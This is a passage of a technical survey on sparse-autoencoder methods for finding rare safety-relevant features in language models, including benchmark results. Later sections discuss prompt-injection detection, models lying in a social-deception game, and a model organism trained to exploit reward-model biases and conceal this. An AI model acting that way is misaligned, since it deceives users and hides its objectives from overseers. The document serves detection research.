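*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, ICML 2026) connects neurons, rather than latents, in a graph. A layer has only a few thousand neurons, and they usually vary on every token, so a modest sample is enough to estimate which ones are active together. The penalty encourages each latent's decoder column to give similar weights to neurons joined by an edge.

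The effect on a rare feature could be large. Take a latent that fires exactly when its feature does, with magnitude $m$ and firing rate $p$. If $\phi^*$ is the correct decoder column, training with such a penalty of weight $\gamma$ minimises

$$p\,m^2\,\|\phi - \phi^*\|^2 + \gamma\,\phi^\top L\,\phi.$$

The first term shrinks as the feature becomes rarer, but the second does not. When two neurons are joined by an edge of weight 1, the penalty leaves the part of the column on which they agree unchanged and multiplies the part on which they differ by $1/(1 + 2\gamma/pm^2)$. For $m = 1$ and $\gamma = 10^{-4}$, a feature with a rate of one in a hundred keeps 98% of the differing part, while one with a rate of one in a million keeps 0.5%.

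A penalty that barely affects common features can therefore almost determine a rare feature's direction. This would help an analyst with few examples if the network spreads the feature evenly over neurons that are usually active together, but it would do harm if the feature depends on a contrast between those neurons. The graph provides little evidence about which is true, because its edges mostly reflect common features. A rare feature contributes to the neurons' co-activation only in proportion to $p$.

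Yeon and colleagues used the learned directions to make language models refuse harmful requests. Their system has a bank of directions and two gates that control when to apply them. On Llama-3-8B, adding the graph penalty to an otherwise identical system improved selective refusal (refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones) by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. The full system also worked on Mistral, Qwen and Phi models.

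These steering gains are substantial, but steering refusal is a different task from recovering a rare feature. Refusal is common in chat models, and the system combines many directions to produce it. A smoothed direction could change the model's behaviour more effectively without matching any one feature more closely.

It is also unclear how much the particular graph matters. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* added a small penalty on squared weights, with no graph, to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Steering succeeded roughly twice as often, and independently trained SAEs had more latents in common. Some of the gain Yeon and colleagues found might therefore come from regularising the weights in general. A run with a shuffled graph would help to test this, but their abstract reports none.

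### Independence across tokens

Text has a natural graph in which each token is next to the one before it. Ordinary SAEs ignore this order, and Lubana and colleagues prove it from the form of the training objective. The objective adds up a separate penalty $\lambda R(z_t)$ for each of the $T$ tokens. Since each penalty is a negative log prior, adding the penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities:

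$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

The prior is a product of identical factors, one for each token position, so it treats the latents on different tokens as independent draws from one distribution. The number of active latents therefore has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

Activations in real models do not behave like this. Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of activations, a rough measure of how many concepts they contain, rises steadily through a text. The preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation.

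They also prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, and reconstruction is accurate, some neighbouring activations must have different sets of active latents. A slowly changing network state could then look like a succession of brief ones. The proof does not show which latents switch, so a particular safety-relevant latent might still be steady.

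Latents can be dependent even under an independent prior, because the data can outweigh the prior. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how long activations stayed elevated along a latent's direction after the latent fired. They stayed elevated longer in ordinary documents than in texts assembled from unrelated sentences, even though the SAEs had no built-in temporal structure. The duration varied widely between latents.

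### What a lasting state gains

A prior that treats tokens as independent can heavily penalise a latent that stays active over many tokens. At a firing rate of one in a million, it adds a penalty of $13.8\sigma^2$ for every token where the latent is active. If the prior instead assumes that the latent stays on for 200 tokens on average, starting a run adds about $19.1\sigma^2$ and ending it about $5.3\sigma^2$, but staying on adds only $0.005\sigma^2$ per token.

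| Length of the activation | Independent prior | Prior that expects runs of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | $13.8\sigma^2$ | $24.4\sigma^2$ |
| 200 tokens | $2{,}763\sigma^2$ | $25.4\sigma^2$ |

The penalty for representing a lasting state falls by a factor of about a hundred, so a much fainter trace on each token is enough, while the penalty for a momentary state nearly doubles. The Laplacian penalty on a chain of tokens has a similar effect. It penalises a latent that rises from 0 to 1 and later returns to 0 for two changes, whether the latent stays on for one token or 200.

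*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) tested this penalty as a baseline for a different loss. Its SAE reserves 20% of its latents for high-level information. A contrastive loss encourages these latents to have similar patterns on adjacent tokens and different patterns on tokens from other texts. Replacing this loss with the squared difference between adjacent tokens made probes on a few latents 7 points less accurate at identifying a question's subject and 10 points less accurate at identifying the question itself, but slightly improved reconstruction.

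A likely reason is that latents can reduce a squared difference by staying small or constant, without encoding anything about the text. The contrastive loss discourages constant latents, and it compares only the direction of the code, so shrinking the code doesn't lower the loss.

Using edges that connect each token to a randomly chosen earlier one, instead of its immediate neighbour, made the probes 11 points better at identifying the question but 10 points worse at identifying parts of speech. The same trade-off could occur with a safety-relevant feature that depends on one particular word.

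Bhalla and colleagues also used their SAE to compare the answers that human raters chose and rejected in a safety dataset from Anthropic. The comparison picked out latents for crime and violent behaviour and showed that rejected answers tended to be longer. A Matryoshka SAE highlighted less relevant latents, such as one for bicycle parts. The result is encouraging for topics that persist across tokens, but crime and violence are not rare in a dataset about harmful requests.

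### Separating slow information from fast

Smoothing all latents equally would damage those that ought to change from one token to the next. Temporal Feature Analysis, the alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, divides each activation into two parts:

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}).$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ from earlier tokens, weighting them by their relevance to the current token. A standard SAE then encodes what is left as the novel code $z_{n,t}$. The sparsity requirement and the independent prior apply only to the novel code.

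On Gemma-2-2B, this method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. The predictable code had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow-changing part of the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the SAEs, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. In 50 synthetic stories, the code was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. It also separated the user's words from the assistant's in chat transcripts, although the team had trained it on a model without chat training.

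A rare state is novel at the first token where it appears, but once it has lasted for a while, the attention layer can predict it from context. It should then move into the predictable code, which can have many active latents at once. An analyst who inspects the sparse novel code might therefore see only the beginning of the state. Lubana and colleagues show readable latents in the novel code, including one for manipulation, but they study the predictable code mainly through its overall geometry.

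Training on Llama models also often failed because the novel part dominated and made the predictable part useless, until the team switched from TopK to BatchTopK. The predictable part dominated in Llama's middle layers but not in a late layer.

Luo and colleagues object to designs that decide in advance which latents should be slow, because this builds the experimenter's expectations into the dictionary. In the Temporal SAEs they tested, the high-level and low-level groups did not differ clearly in how long their latents' signals lasted. Their own Persistent SAE learns a coefficient $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999 for each latent and reconstructs activations from a running state:

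$$h_{j,t} = a_{j,t} + \lambda_j\,(h_{j,t-1} - a_{j,t}),$$

where $a_{j,t}$ is the latent's ordinary activation on token $t$. At $\lambda_j = 0.99$, a single activation of size 1 adds only 0.01 to the state, while 200 in a row raise it to about 0.87. Most latents learned to be fast, and a small number became slow.

They tested the design on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page to redirect an AI agent. They ran Gemma-2-2B on transcripts of another model's work and trained a linear probe to detect an injection at the end of the untrusted text. They then applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. They used only failed attacks, so the probe could not rely on the agent's harmful actions.

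Fast latents and ordinary SAEs detected the injection best where it occurred, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens. The slowest 1% of latents kept a clearer signal at longer distances. Pushing the activation along their directions also changed Gemma's answer to the question of whether an injection had occurred. A latent with $\lambda_j = 0.99$ would keep only 3% of its original state after 350 tokens, so the retained signal must come either from coefficients close to the maximum or from latents that fire again.

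This is the closest any of these experiments comes to monitoring a lasting safety-relevant state, though the injections were not rare in the test data. The result is also about the model reading the transcript, so it does not show that the agent itself retained a representation of the attack. Slow latents were harder to explain from their strongest activations than fast ones, scoring 0.79 against 0.89 on Gemma. A very rare latent might not learn the right timescale, because its $\lambda_j$ gets a useful training signal only around the few passages where it fires.

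### Averaging over a passage

As the weight of a Laplacian penalty increases, the units in a connected graph all approach their average. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) applies that limit directly by averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation before passing them to the SAE. Turns in its training data average about 168 tokens. If the noise on each token were independent, averaging would make a feature that lasts the whole turn stand out from the noise about 13 times more, and one that fires on a single token about 13 times less.

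In one example, a chatbot wrongly states that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had latents for incorrect answers to such puzzles and for confident mathematical errors. An ordinary SAE's latents captured the digits and the numerical reasoning but not the error. Der and colleagues chose the example by hand to illustrate the contrast.

Der and colleagues also compared the methods on 2,000 turns. When another AI model judged which list of latents described a turn more completely, the turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its comparisons. But when the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten from the latents alone, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged list and 95.0% of the time with the ordinary SAE's latents, if each was represented by its highest activation in the turn. They attribute this gap to rare, token-specific latents, which averaging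 discards.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) average over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of their dictionary's latents, 34.8% represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE. To count, a latent needed at least six consistent examples from different documents, so one that fired in only a few documents would have failed. After the team removed giveaway words such as "wait", their SAE detected 66% of the places where a model revised its plan, while the two token-level SAEs, including one with a temporal loss, each detected less than 5%.

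A second version predicts the average of a neighbouring passage instead of reconstructing its own. It was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. But this objective does not reward the SAE for representing something that occurs in one passage and has no effect on the next, such as a single lie.

### Situational awareness as a lasting state

A prior that favours persistence seems well suited to detecting situational awareness. Whether a model is being tested seldom changes from one sentence to the next, so a representation of it could remain active throughout a transcript. Deception might also last that long if a model maintains a false story, but it might be confined to one sentence in an otherwise honest answer. The prior would make sustained deception easier to detect but brief deception harder.

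However, a fact can remain true for a whole conversation without the network representing it on every token, because later tokens can use attention to retrieve it from wherever it is stored. Der and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks collect information about a sentence at its full stop, and they observe that latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions. Luo and colleagues likewise found that slower latents fire relatively often on punctuation and conjunctions. If a network records at only a few such positions that it is under test, a penalty on differences between adjacent tokens would shrink these isolated activations. A running state works better because it carries each activation forward without requiring neighbouring activations to match.

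No prior over tokens increases the number of independent examples. Der and colleagues trained on about 1.58 million turns, so a state that occurs in one turn in a million would appear in one or two of them. An ordinary SAE would train on several hundred tokens with the feature, all from those one or two turns.

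## Comparing structured penalties with simpler remedies on planted features

Every structured penalty depends on an assumption about which units belong together, and that assumption may be wrong. Other remedies for missed rare features avoid this assumption by changing the training text, the loss or the optimiser. A structured penalty is worth the extra risk only if it outperforms them. Planted features allow the clearest comparison, because researchers put them into synthetic data and can count every miss and false alarm.

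### Training on text where the feature is common

One simple remedy is to train on text that contains the feature more often. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start from a small seed set of text on the subject, search the language model's pretraining corpus for similar passages, and fine-tune an existing general-purpose SAE on what they find. They call the result a Specialized SAE. Their preferred search method is dense retrieval, in which a separate network turns each passage into a vector and the search returns passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of the seed text. This method can find relevant passages that share few words with the seed.

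Retrieval can make a feature much more frequent in the training data, provided the corpus contains examples of it. Suppose a feature fires on one in a million tokens, or 10,000 times in a corpus of 10 billion. If a search returns 14 million tokens that include half of those occurrences, the feature fires on about one in 2,800 tokens in the new training set, roughly 360 times as often as before. The same amount of training then includes more examples of the feature, which increases the benefit of having a latent for it and speeds up learning.

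In one experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then fine-tuned a 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma-2B on the retrieved text. When they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted physics text better than it did with an SAE that had the same number of active latents but was fine-tuned on ordinary web text. Dense retrieval also did better than keyword search, especially on physics questions in a different format from the papers. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the questions. An analyst with only a few transcripts of deception would face the same risk of fitting the SAE to the transcripts' format.

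The Specialized SAE also covered more of the rare words in physics papers. Muhamed and colleagues counted a word as covered if it was among the ten words that some latent promoted most strongly. This is indirect evidence, since a latent that promotes a word may not fire every time the corresponding concept appears.

Their most striking result comes from a test of bias. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They then removed the latents carrying gender information and tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 76.0% with general-purpose SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs specialised on 8 million tokens, which they retrieved using just five biographies.

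Retraining the classifier afterwards reduced this advantage to half a percentage point (89.5% against 89.0%). The team also used labelled examples from the balanced set to choose which latents to remove, and gender is not a rare feature. The result shows that specialisation can give finer control within a subject, but it doesn't measure how many occurrences of a rare feature an SAE detects.

### Tilting the loss towards badly reconstructed tokens

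Even in specialised text, some features are much rarer than others. An SAE normally minimises the average loss over a batch, where one badly reconstructed token has little influence. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss,

$$\tilde L_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the ordinary SAE loss on token $i$ of a batch of $N$, and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the average loss. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Its gradient is a weighted average of the tokens' gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{tL_i}$.

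For example, suppose that 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 5.

| Tilt | Tilted loss | Weight of the bad token in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 1.004 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 75% |

The tilt gives more weight to tokens with large errors, whatever the cause. These include tokens with a strong feature that has no latent, but they can also include garbled text. A faint feature that adds only 0.25 to the loss gains little, because at a tilt of 2 its tokens count just 1.65 times as much as the others. If a batch does not contain the feature, the tilted loss is no better than the ordinary one.

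Muhamed and colleagues first tried the loss on a small model trained on children's stories, using an SAE with 64 latents and a tilt of one billion. With a tilt that large, the token with the largest error in each batch gets nearly all the weight. The tilted SAE had a lower maximum error and lower errors on rare words, but a slightly higher average error. On physics text, a larger tilt increased the share of covered words that were rare. Written descriptions of the latents also predicted their activations more accurately than they did with the ordinary loss.

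However, tilted latents tended to respond more broadly, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as giving up some precision for better recall. That could be a bad trade for a very rare feature, because even a few false alarms per million tokens can outnumber the true cases. Muhamed and colleagues also warn that high tilts can make training slow and numerically unstable.

### Reweighting the reconstruction error

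A tilted loss gives tokens different weights. Cui and colleagues instead give different weights to the coordinates of the activation, and minimise

$$\sum_i \gamma_i^2\,(x_i - \hat x_i)^2, \qquad \gamma_i = s_i^{\alpha},$$

where $s_i$ is the variance of coordinate $i$ and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights differ. They reason that an SAE can reconstruct an activation well without recovering the features behind it, and that this is most likely in coordinates where many features overlap. Such coordinates should therefore count for less. Since nobody can observe the overlap directly, they use high variance as a sign that a coordinate has little of it.

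In a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, reweighting recovered the features more accurately when many of them were active at once. On Pythia-160M, it helped a language model predict a latent's activations from a written description, raising accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points across Pythia's 12 layers.

This remedy targets overlap rather than rarity, and it could make a rare feature harder to learn. A feature contributes to a coordinate's variance roughly in proportion to its firing rate, so common features largely determine the weights. With $\alpha = 1$, a coordinate with half the variance of another counts a quarter as much in the loss. Assigning a latent to a rare feature that lies mainly along low-variance coordinates would then reduce the loss even less.

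### Giving rare and common features the same learning rate

Vafaii and colleagues propose BeFOND, which addresses slow learning and interference together. Its prior treats latents as independent, so it is a good test of how much an analyst can gain without assuming structure.

BeFOND has no encoder. Each latent is either on or off, and the method estimates the probability $r_i$ that latent $i$ is on. It starts from a prior probability for each latent and repeatedly revises the estimates. With noise of unit variance, the evidence for latent $i$ is

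$$a_i = \phi_i^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\phi_i\|^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} (\phi_i^\top \phi_j)\, r_j,$$

where $\phi_i$ is its decoder column. The last term subtracts what overlapping latents already explain. In the earlier example with rain and a sprinkler, BeFOND gives the sprinkler a probability of 0.229 with the ambiguous roof and 0.020 with the wet one. Both are closer to the correct values, 0.292 and 0.033, than the best single-projection encoder came.

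The other half of the method changes how the decoder learns. Let $\Phi$ be the current dictionary, $\Phi^*$ the best dictionary for the current batch, and $E$ the matrix of average products between pairs of latents. Ordinary gradient descent and BeFOND's natural gradient move the dictionary as follows:

$$\text{ordinary: } \dot\Phi = -\eta\,(\Phi - \Phi^*)\,E, \qquad \text{natural: } \dot\Phi = -\eta\,(\Phi - \Phi^*).$$

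For a single feature, $E$ is its firing rate $p$, the factor that makes rare features slow to learn. By the time gradient descent has removed 90% of the error for a feature with $p = 0.1$, it has removed about 0.2% for one with $p = 10^{-4}$. The natural gradient divides out $p$, so both errors fall by the same fraction.

Vafaii and colleagues prove this for a fixed batch with fixed estimates of which latents are on. They also assume that the average products under the prior match those in the batch. If the match is approximate, the rates are only approximately equal. The rule can't make up for missing examples. When a feature appears once in hundreds of batches, a large correction based on that one token may also pick up whatever else was unusual about it.

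### A benchmark with 16,384 planted features

The main tests of BeFOND use a synthetic benchmark from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which plants 16,384 features as directions in a 768-dimensional space. The generator makes each activation by choosing which features fire, drawing a strength for each, and adding up their directions, scaled by those strengths. About 34 features fire at a time.

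Firing rates range from $5 \times 10^{-4}$ to 0.4 and follow a Zipf law with an exponent of 0.5. Chanin (2026) reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees and the other 5,504 stand alone. A child feature can fire only when its parent does, and no two siblings fire together. The benchmark also adds weak correlations between features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training dictionaries of only 4,096 latents, since real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than the network has features. They use F1 to score how well each latent detects the planted feature closest to its direction. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's activations where the feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects), so it is high only when both are high.

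Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, did best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled examples reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The gap shows that the SAEs missed information that even a linear method could extract. But the SAEs' F1 averages over latents, so a feature without a latent doesn't lower it, and a dictionary could score well while missing every feature in the rarest bands.

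Matryoshka SAEs did worse with only about 15 active latents at a time. Many latents stopped firing, or fired so rarely that the test counted them as dead. A version of the auxiliary loss that revives latents separately in each nested portion reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the drop to dead latents, not to the nested design itself, but an analyst who needs those latents for rare features still loses them.

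Later work has closed the gap with the probes on this benchmark. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Anthropic's Claude model found changes that raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97. One was to start training with more active latents and gradually reduce the number. Bussmann reports that his Claude agents reached 0.989 with a check on whether removing each active latent would harm the reconstruction. However, the discussion of *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* includes the suspicion that many of the high scores come from over-optimising for this one synthetic model.

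### Results for the rarest quarter

Vafaii and colleagues ran a version of the benchmark that tests rare features more directly. They gave each dictionary 16,384 latents, one per planted feature, and trained it on about 200 million samples. They matched latents to features one to one and averaged the F1 scores of the least frequent quarter of the features. Features the dictionary misses lower this average.

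| Method | F1 on the rarest quarter | Average active latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 45 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 35 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 20 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.524 | 35 | 149 |
| Mean-field inference with Adam | 0.726 | 54 | 570 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.824 | 30 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.952 | 36 | 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, modified training | 0.585 | 45 | 504 |
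| JumpReLU, modified training | 0.729 | 40 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified training | 0.846 | 35 | 495 |

The first seven rows are averages of three runs, while each modified version was run once. The modifications include ways of keeping latents alive, a learning rate that falls towards the end of training, and a different number of active latents. Mean-field inference estimates the latents iteratively, as BeFOND does, but it trains its decoder with Adam.

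Comparing Matryoshka with BatchTopK is the closest available test of whether an objective that encourages hierarchy helps with rare features. Matryoshka was ahead by 0.107 with the original training, which is more than the variation between runs, and by 0.261 with the modified training. Neither comparison is a matched ablation, so the nested objective may have caused some, all or none of the difference. In the original versions, Matryoshka used 20 active latents and BatchTopK used 35. In the modified versions, Matryoshka replaced silent latents with new ones that pointed towards the remaining error, while BatchTopK reserved each latent's strongest activation in a batch.

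Training details mattered more than hierarchy in these results. The modifications raised Matryoshka's score by 0.441 and raised the score of JumpReLU, which has no hierarchy, by 0.542. Even the old L1 recipe scored higher than the unmodified Matryoshka SAE. BeFOND, which treats latents as independent, scored highest.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence against a consistent benefit from the nested objective. It tested SAEs on the same benchmark and measured how closely learned directions matched the planted ones. With 20 active latents, Matryoshka scored 0.309 and BatchTopK 0.322. With 100, the scores were 0.375 and 0.489. A plain TopK SAE did best both times, scoring 0.644 and 0.825. The study reused training settings from another synthetic task, which may partly explain why its ranking differs from that of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

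Dictionary width can change the ranking too. With 4,096 latents, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. The method used overlaps between features to reduce its error without learning the features. With one latent per feature, it was second to BeFOND among the unmodified methods.

### How far these results apply to real rare features

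Even the rarest planted features are common compared with many that matter to safety. At the minimum rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, a feature fires about 100,000 times in 200 million samples, while a feature with a rate of one in a million would fire about 200 times. BeFOND's score of 0.952 therefore shows that an SAE can learn features of very unequal frequency when it has many examples of each. It provides little evidence about features with only a few hundred examples.

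The planted trees bias the overall scores towards methods designed to find trees, but the direction of the bias is less clear for the rarest quarter of features. The benchmark assigns features to trees from most to least common, so the 5,504 features outside the trees have the lowest specified frequencies. By those frequencies, the rarest quarter contains no tree features. Vafaii and colleagues instead use measured frequencies, which are lower than specified for some tree features because siblings can't fire together, so their rarest quarter is probably a mixture of features with and without parents. Reporting the two kinds separately would make the comparison more useful for judging tree penalties.

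Some parts of the test also suit BeFOND:

- Its latents are either on or off, and a planted feature usually fires with about the same strength each time. Vafaii and colleagues also turned off an option that makes a child's strength depend on its parent's.
- They counted a BeFOND latent as active when its probability exceeded one half, but an SAE latent as active at any value above zero. A higher threshold might have removed some of the SAEs' false alarms.
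- The number of latents equals the true number of features, which nobody knows for a real network.
- BeFOND's current implementation takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

BeFOND's advantage was smaller with only 4,096 latents, where its learned directions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the planted ones, against 0.76 for Matryoshka. It is unclear how much of its success on rare features comes from the natural gradient. After 1,000 updates, the full method had a higher rare-feature F1 (0.280) than either version that trained the decoder with ordinary gradient descent had after 100,000. But most SAEs use Adam, which already reduces the imbalance, and BeFOND and mean-field inference with Adam differ in more than the optimizer.

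BeFOND's benefits carry over to a real language model to some extent. On Gemma-2-2B, with 524,288 latents and 50 million training tokens, a single BeFOND latent identified concepts with an average accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for the best Matryoshka SAE. On RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity without disturbing others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK 0.748. After about 6 million training tokens, BeFOND matched the single-concept accuracy of Google's published SAE, which Google trained on 8 billion. These tests mostly concern ordinary concepts, so they don't show that BeFOND would find a rare one.

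### A fairer experiment

Standard benchmarks on real models are too noisy to show whether structured penalties work better than simpler remedies. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points, and scored them on 34 measures. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven measures, four of them for reconstruction. Dictionaries with and without a structured penalty could easily differ by less than the noise. Planted features avoid this problem, and the SynthSAEBench generator already accepts any set of firing rates.

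A suitable experiment would add features that fire at rates of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$ to the existing, more common features. In a billion samples, they would fire about 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 times. At the speed Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report, generating that many samples takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, and training one dictionary of 4,096 latents would take about an hour and a half. Some of the rare features should have a parent or a group, and others neither. Those with a parent should occasionally fire without it, because an analyst needs to know whether the penalty hides such cases.

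The experiment also has to define what counts as the wrong structure for a penalty. Shuffling the positions of untrained latents in a tree has no effect, because training can put any feature in any position. The latents for more common features therefore need fixed meanings from the start, for example from a few labelled examples of each parent feature. The latents intended for rare features should start at random. Every method should receive the same starting dictionary, so that only the connections differ.

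| Structure | Connection of each free latent | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | To the parent or group of a rare feature | Whether accurate information helps |
| Wrong | To another parent or group with the same firing rate | How much a mistake costs, and whether any structure at all would help |
| Absent | None | What the same training achieves without the penalty |

If the correct and wrong structures helped equally, the benefit would have to come from something other than knowing how the features are related, such as the extra regularisation. A structure with half its connections correct would be closer to what an analyst could realistically provide.

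The researcher should compare the structured methods with the best versions of the simple ones: a BatchTopK SAE with modified training, the tilted loss, BeFOND, and fine-tuning on samples selected for similarity to a few examples. In the full-width test, BeFOND kept every latent's prior probability at $10^{-5}$ or above. That floor would be 100 times too high for the rarest band, so the researcher should lower it. Each method also needs the same number of tuning runs and several random seeds.

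The methods should be compared once with equal data and once with equal compute. If every method sees the same billion samples once, BeFOND uses far more computation than BatchTopK, so the second comparison should let BatchTopK use that extra computation for more passes or a wider dictionary. For retrieval, all the samples searched should count as data, even if the SAE trains on only a few of them.

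The results should give recall and false-alarm rate separately for each frequency band, because F1 depends on how rare a feature is as well as how well the latent detects it. Suppose a latent detects 90% of a feature's occurrences and fires on one in a million samples without the feature. If the feature occurs in $10^{-4}$ of samples, about 99% of the latent's activations are correct and its F1 is 0.94. If the feature occurs in $10^{-7}$ of samples, only about 8% are correct and F1 falls to 0.15, even though the latent's recall and false-alarm rate are the same.

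A random test set would also contain too few examples of the rarest features. A feature with a rate of $10^{-7}$ would appear on average 0.1 times in one million samples, the number Vafaii and colleagues used for testing. To measure recall to within about three percentage points, the researcher can make the generator switch on each rare feature in, say, 1,000 samples, while keeping its usual relationship with its parent and group. Measuring false alarms requires a separate set of at least 100 million ordinary samples, with the activation threshold chosen beforehand on other data.

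The lowest band would be the most informative because accurate outside information should help most there. With only about 100 examples, even an optimiser that learns equally fast from rare and common features has very little data. A structured penalty would pass the test if the correct connections improved recall in that band without adding false alarms, the wrong connections did not, and no simpler method did as well.

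## Testing for deception and situational awareness in real models

Researchers don't know the true features of a real model, so they cannot count misses and false alarms as they can with planted features. For deception, they can partly rely on behaviour, by checking which latents fired when a model's answer to a user contradicted text it was just given. Situational awareness is harder to check because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

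### What would show that a latent tracks deception

A latent's label usually describes the texts that activate it most strongly. To show that it tracks deception by the model itself, researchers would need four further results:

- It fires when the model deceives someone without an instruction to do so.
- It stays silent when the model merely discusses lying, for example in a summary of a spy novel.
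- It does both in scenarios unlike the ones used to find it.
- Suppressing it makes the model more honest, and an equally strong but unrelated change does not.

The second result would rule out latents like those in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on film dialogue about revenge. The third matters because most deception experiments use staged scenarios. Linear probe results in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) suggest that models can readily identify current deception tests as artificial. A latent that separates staged lies from ordinary honest chats might therefore respond to the staging rather than the lying. Comparing lies with honest answers in the same scenario avoids this problem.

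The fourth result needs a careful control. Steering pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction as it writes. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), latents that activated most strongly on AI systems' disclaimers about themselves had a different effect when used for steering. One small model adopted a contemplative voice and another a collective "we". Steering along the latents' directions also harmed unrelated tasks, while random directions that distorted the activations equally did not, so other latents are a stricter control.

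### Labelled latents during strategic lies

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked for latents with deception-related labels while models lied in a game. They gave each model a transcript of five rounds in which it secretly led one faction. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only two games.

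In Gemma 2, the latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy activated reliably. The team then adjusted more than 100 latents in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Turning down any single latent with a deception-related label did not stop the lying. Turning down three together occasionally did, but it also made the answers much less coherent. By contrast, turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

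These latents fail the first and fourth tests, but the reason is unclear. The prompt told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the lies were not spontaneous, and a model might represent a bluff in a game differently from deceiving a user. The automatic labels could also be wrong. Or the cause could be absorption, with a latent for bluffing in party games firing in place of a general deception latent. A tree penalty might help in that case. To check for absorption, researchers could train a linear probe on lies and honest answers in the game, then look for a specific latent that points in the probe's direction and fires when the general one does not.

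DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled latents. On 149 prompts about insider trading, average activations separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. However, the latents that differed most concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These latents seem to track whether the model made the trade rather than whether it lied.

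A larger catalogue of labelled latents does not necessarily cover deception. The Safe-SAIL project catalogued 1,758 safety-related latents, but its domains do not include deception.

An independent analysis compared more closely matched responses. It used a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. This one, based on Llama 3.3 70B, exploits biases in the system that scored its answers during training and hides that it does so. The data contained 3,573 pairs of responses. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt, but one concealed this objective and the other confessed it. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, 43 of 65,536 latents differed significantly between the two kinds of response.

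Some of the 43 latents appear to track an evasive style. One fires on phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise for the user's question before a vague answer. When the original model, without the deceptive training, was run on the same responses, the praise latent still showed about half the difference (0.0200 against 0.0398), so that part must come from the wording. A third latent is more promising because its difference appeared only in the deceptive model. But the analysis included no steering, and with thousands of pairs even a small average difference can pass the correction. The result therefore does not show how reliably any of these latents would identify a single deceptive response.

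### Latents compared with dense activations

A monitor can use a probe that combines many latents, so it does not need a single clean one. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (July 2026) tested whether such a probe works better on SAE latents than on the original ("dense") activations. They took both from the same layer of Gemma-2-27B, using a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents. They trained the probes on 1,000 samples from a general collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie.

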